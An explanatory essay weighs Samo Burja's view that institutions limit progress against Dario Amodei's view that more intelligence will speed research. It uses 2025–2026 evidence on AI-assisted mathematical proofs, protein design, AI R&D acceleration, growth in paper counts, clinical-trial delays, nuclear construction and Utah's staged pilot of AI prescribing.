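Despite this optimism, Burja gave only 30% odds that the present civilisation will reach the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that it transforms the world in ways no one can predict. In the other 70%, he imagines people thousands of years from now marvelling that primitive North Americans burned rocks for fuel and yet built data centres, and might have had a superintelligence if they had built five times as many. The 70% also includes disasters caused by AI itself, such as a war in which someone uses it to destroy something modern society depends on. Burja did not explain how he arrived at the number, so it is best taken as a sign of how optimistic he felt. He thinks it makes sense to invest as if AI will succeed, because most of the futures in which any investment pays off include a real AI revolution.

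His pessimism comes from the same theory as his earlier essays. He considers it "far from certain" that society can preserve its practical engineering knowledge. There are far more documents than ever, but a solar flare or a cyberwar could erase hard drives everywhere. A censor with a powerful AI could also delete nearly every copy of a file on internet-connected computers, while a censor in 1500 had to hunt down printers and search private libraries.

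Burja gave a better example of tacit knowledge when he discussed China. The American government blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China in 2018. Burja said that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, employs retired TSMC engineers, and that Chinese companies sometimes hire retired ASML engineers to help them copy the machines. Presumably the companies would not need these engineers if documents were enough.

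Burja also noted that society wastes the intelligence it already has. Some anonymous posters on X understand obscure industries better than many professional investors, but lack the credentials to be hired for that knowledge. His theory would suggest that organisations that cannot use clever people may also fail to use clever machines, though he did not draw that conclusion himself. He said that demand for AI still exceeded supply, and that supply might eventually catch up.

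Burja also remarked that the heads of AI companies had lowered their promises, from curing all diseases to working with regulators to speed up drug development and testing. He used this to argue that investors were not yet getting carried away, and guessed that the executives were trying to reassure people with money who dislike technology. One could also see the change as an admission that institutions set the pace.

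### Has Burja changed his mind?

Burja's 2026 argument seems to conflict with his 2021 essay, which held that a society cannot simply industrialise again once it has lost the necessary trust. In 2026 he suggested that demand for a new technology might be enough. He did not mention the essay in the interview with The Singularity, so it is unclear how he would reconcile the two.

He may have changed his mind. The 2021 essay called for new social technologies and a new basis for friendship, and the 2026 argument includes neither. It relies instead on companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on machines, which few people expected in 2021. If that is enough to restart industry, then the problem was due more to a lack of demand, and less to a lack of trust, than he had thought.

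The other possibility is that he now considers demand necessary but not sufficient. This fits better with his 30% estimate, and with the advantage that Jaffee and Burja expect for societies that can organise people and resources effectively. It also fits the places he expects to boom. These include Taiwan, South Korea and the Dutch towns around ASML, and they never stopped making advanced machines, unlike the Western societies in the 2021 essay, which had let their manufacturing decline. The build-out has rewarded functional institutions that already existed in these places, but it has not yet shown that money can create such institutions where they are missing.

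Demand might help to rebuild them, though. Engineers can pass on their tacit knowledge only while there is something to build. Burja made a similar point about nuclear power. He thinks China may lead in new kinds of reactor because it has had so much practice building the existing kind. Demand can also create political pressure for reform. The pipeline company Williams, which is building gas plants for data centres, has cited the AI race in urging Congress to make permits easier to get. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to do this.

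TSMC's factory in Arizona is an early test of whether chipmaking knowledge can move between countries. In 2023 the company delayed the factory's opening because it could not find enough skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory now produces advanced chips, so the knowledge can move, at least when experienced people move with it. It will take longer to find out whether Arizona can train its own next generation of workers and eventually run such a factory without help from Taiwan.

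## What AI did in research in 2025 and 2026

The theory in Burja's essays implies that a research institution that has stopped working will get little out of AI, but he did not discuss AI tools in laboratories, universities or regulatory agencies in his 2026 interview on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity. His closest remark was that "AI has almost made philosophical progress empirically", by which he meant that building language models had helped clarify old questions about language. He also claimed that the models had disproved Noam Chomsky's approach to linguistics, a claim many linguists would dispute.

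If a shortage of intelligence was holding research back, progress should have sped up wherever AI became good enough. If institutions were the limit, AI should have produced more ideas but not many more usable results. So far the answer varies greatly by field.

### Amodei's case for intelligence

Amodei made the opposing case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), before most of the evidence existed. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he used to work in biology and neuroscience. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

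Amodei doubts that such a system would transform the world in days, and equally doubts that it would add very little. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help much. Research likewise needs other things besides intelligence, and he lists five that could run short:

- time, because cells grow and machines run at their own speed
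- data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are
- predictability, since nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead
- the cooperation of people, whose laws, habits and governments can block a working technology
- room within the laws of physics

Burja's theory is mostly about human cooperation. Amodei accepts that this can be a serious limit, citing nuclear power and supersonic flight. But he expects intelligence to get around most limits over time, for instance through new experiments that don't need live animals.

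His boldest forecast is for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His reasons are that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, that many could have come years earlier, and that the successful projects were often small and neglected.

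Much of this evidence would support Burja's view equally well. He also thinks that a few scientists matter most, and a neglected project suggests that somebody had the right idea and an institution failed to back it. Amodei himself mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. The University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó in 1995, and she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for the work that made those vaccines possible. More intelligence would have helped her only if the people who awarded grants had had it, or if it had made her experiments cheap enough to run without grants. CRISPR is a better example for Amodei. Biologists found it in bacteria in the 1980s, but for most of the next 25 years nobody thought of using it to edit genes.

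### Proofs, proteins and AI research

Mathematics has since provided the best evidence for Amodei's view. Walker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cites a New Scientist report from January 2026 that amateurs using AI had stunned professional mathematicians with their progress on long-standing problems. A month later, physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in the way gluons scatter, a subject that physicists had studied for 40 years. (Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.)

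Much larger results followed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the company published it a week later.

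These results count against the claim that institutions limit progress everywhere. Mathematicians had wanted to solve both problems for decades, and no committee blocked them. The problems were very hard, as the economists' account of stagnation would suggest, and applying much more intelligence solved them.

Mathematics had an unusual institutional advantage, though. Volunteers had spent years building Lean's library of formal mathematics, so mathematicians could trust a proof without waiting for referees. One could call this a social technology in Burja's sense. It settles whether a proof is right, but not who deserves credit for it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, but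 mathematicians can use the theorem in the meantime.

The protein results are less complete. A protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell, can be the starting point for a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of binding for all five targets the company tried. A general-purpose model produced the designs, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The overall success rate was 11%, according to OpenAI (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

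Eleven per cent is more useful than it sounds, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had the same independent chance of binding, the chance of at least one success among 20 would be:

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90

Real targets differ in difficulty, so a laboratory could do much better or worse than this. Binding is also an early step, and a protein can bind well and still be toxic, break down too quickly in the body or have no effect on the disease.

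AI has also sped up research on AI itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. But it fits what Amodei had already written. In *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Lockwood quotes Amodei's view that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

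An AI company is probably the easiest place for this to happen. Its researchers can run most experiments without outside approval and can often see within hours whether a change has worked. Anthropic is also a young company run by scientists, and Burja said on Buying Into the Singularity that someone there must be a live player, because the company changes course so often and so successfully. METR's estimate therefore shows high returns to intelligence inside an organisation that Burja would already expect to do well, and is weak evidence about hospitals or government laboratories.

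### More papers without more progress

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the best argument that institutions will absorb AI. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), they point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they consider. For example, 90% of the discoveries honoured with a Nobel Prize in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

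They think the number of papers may itself be slowing science. Nobody can read more than a small part of them, so scientists concentrate on work that is already famous, and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. Universities reward people for publishing often, which makes a risky project that might yield one paper after several years a poor career choice. If they are right, using AI to write papers faster doesn't address what is slowing science.

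This is close to Burja's view, but it blames incentives more than lost knowledge or missing founders. Most of the evidence for the slowdown also predates language models, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of progress has flaws. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, scores low on one index of "disruptive" papers, though it won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

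Studies of AI users partly support the toll-booth argument. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model trained to identify research that used AI. Compared with other scientists, those who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. The study measured the range of topics by representing papers as points in a space where similar papers lie close together. Research that used AI covered a 4.6% smaller range, with 22% less engagement between scientists working on related questions.

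*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, notes that the career advantages are associated with AI use, which does not show that AI caused them. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The 4.6% narrowing is also small, and could arise because most older AI methods need large data sets, which exist only for some questions.

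Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, used preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, to study newer AI tools. After authors started using language models, they posted about a third more papers on a server for physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. They also cited a wider range of work, including newer and less famous papers. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* cites both this study and the previous one. Together, the two studies give good evidence that AI raises the number of papers, but mixed evidence that it narrows science.

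Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing was no longer a reliable sign of good work, which makes it harder for reviewers to decide which papers deserve their time. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of older machine-learning methods had already caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They add that AI could help find such errors if journals and funders rewarded this work.

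Their argument about understanding comes closest to what Burja calls knowledge succession. As a young mathematician, William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field. He later thought that few living mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had at the time. AI could do this to many fields at once, leaving many correct theorems and few people able to extend them. How much that would matter depends partly on whether AI can extend them itself.

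A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted the essay, objected that it was based on the models of July 2025, while the forecasts it opposed were about much more powerful ones. The proofs of 2026 partly support this objection, because they solved problems that mathematicians had long thought important rather than just adding to the number of papers.

### What happens after the idea

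A proof is nearly finished once someone has found it, but most of the work on a new drug or reactor comes after the initial design. Some of the delays that follow are physical and would remain under any set of rules, while others depend on how people have organised the work.

| Result | What it needs next | Physical delay | Institutional delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A check by computer | Computing time | Little, apart from credit and prizes |
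| AI training method | A trial run and tests | Computing time and the supply of chips | Mostly the company's own decisions |
| Drug | Laboratory work and human trials | The pace of cells, bodies and diseases | Funding, contracts, recruitment and review |
| Reactor | Permits and construction | Making, assembling and testing large parts | Licensing, financing and lost building skills |

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before human trials begin. If AI made those first four years of work ten times as fast, the drug would take 8.4 years, so development overall would be about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the work before trials took no time, development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

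Amodei has two good replies. One is that biologists can pursue many drugs at once. If ten times as many enter trials each year, ten times as many can come out, even though the first ones still take years. The other is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a much better drug could pass a much smaller trial.

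Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* answers that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed, though not entirely, since a smaller trial usually finishes recruiting sooner. The article's other objections are hard to dismiss. Trials for chronic diseases such as osteoporosis are so expensive that companies avoid them even when good animal models exist. AI also needs data from early human studies to design better drugs, so slow trials hold back drug design too. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that even in research on cells, Amodei's forecast would require much faster experiments and better data.

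The Covid vaccines show how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of delay. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so more intelligence at the design stage could have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine only in December. A large part of that wait looks physical, because the main trial could not end until enough volunteers had caught the disease naturally. But researchers could have infected volunteers deliberately, which would have been faster and riskier, and the decision not to was institutional. Amodei thinks approval of the mRNA vaccines could have taken about two months instead of nine.

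Nuclear power supports Burja more strongly. He said on Buying Into the Singularity that there was "no physical reason" for the world not to have become a nuclear-powered civilisation. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build two new reactors in 2008, received it in 2012, and began commercial operation of the first in 2023. Faster permits could therefore have saved at most four of those 15 years. An executive order of May 2025 gave the American regulator 18 months to decide on new reactors, but the longer delay at Vogtle was in construction, because the industry had built very little for decades. Chinese builders took about nine years over their first reactor of the same design, and now usually finish a reactor in five to seven. The difference suggests that lost practical skill, which Burja emphasises, can delay a project more than permits do. AI might help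 to plan such a project, but the construction would still need skilled workers such as welders.

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing is about adoption, not research, but it shows an institution using patient counts to decide when to reduce human oversight. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients from October 2026. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

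These stages need not take long. At an illustrative 20 patients a day, the system would reach the 500th in 25 days. It is limited more by having to choose from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, however broad its medical knowledge. Utah's caution slows adoption, but it isn't a sign of decay. A dead player would not be expected to write a new procedure for an unfamiliar situation, as Utah did, and the early reviews should produce evidence for deciding what to allow next.

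### Going around the old institutions

New institutions might replace old ones that are slow. OpenAI did not need permission from a mathematics department to work on Navier–Stokes, and Walker's amateurs did not need a degree. Amodei suggests AI could help create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Burja described data centres in orbit partly as a way to escape "the regulatory constraints and political constraints of Earth", and noted that companies already build in Texas because the rules there are easier.

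AI might also let a few people repair an old institution from within. Lavingia works on the Individual Master File, the IRS database of American tax records, which dates from 1962 and runs on millions of lines of code that fewer and fewer programmers can read. He argues that one person with AI agents can now rebuild what no human team could, and says small teams at the IRS are proving it. This would remove one obstacle Burja describes, which is that some work is so obscure that managers cannot judge or replace the people who do it. But new software would not by itself simplify the tax code or the procedures that grew up around the old system.

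An agency can also adopt AI without changing much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a federal inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, about half deployed or in pilot. The article raises the concern that automation will entrench the bureaucracy. The count can't settle this because it doesn't measure whether any agency now does its job better.

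Slow results so far do not prove that institutions will always waste AI. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares it with earlier technologies that took a long time to raise productivity. Electric motors are the classic case. Many factories first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Burja made a similar argument about cars in 2020, and on this view universities and hospitals may benefit from AI once they reorganise. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects the university to survive AI, though perhaps in a form that people won't like. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that the hardest problem for any social technology is getting users, a problem that any replacement for the university would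 also face.

Burja's theory of live players predicts the success of new AI companies, and he counts OpenAI's Sam Altman as a live player. But the theory risks explaining every outcome, since one could attribute an old laboratory's waste of AI to decay and a new company's good use of it to a live player in charge. Burja's test for a live player is whether someone repeatedly makes successful changes of strategy, which an observer can judge only afterwards.

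A fairer test is whether average universities and hospitals start making many more discoveries simply by buying access to AI, without new leaders or a new structure. If they did, Burja's theory would be hard to defend. There is an early hint of this in mathematics. In November 2026 Buckmaster, a university professor, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluid speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). One proof by an exceptional mathematician and a collaborator at an AI company is weak evidence about universities in general, but it shows that a scientist can do such work without leaving a university.

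New companies find it much harder to bypass institutions that control something they need. SpaceX needed launch licences as well as NASA's money. An AI company that designs a promising drug still needs hospitals to test it, patients willing to take it and a regulator to approve it.
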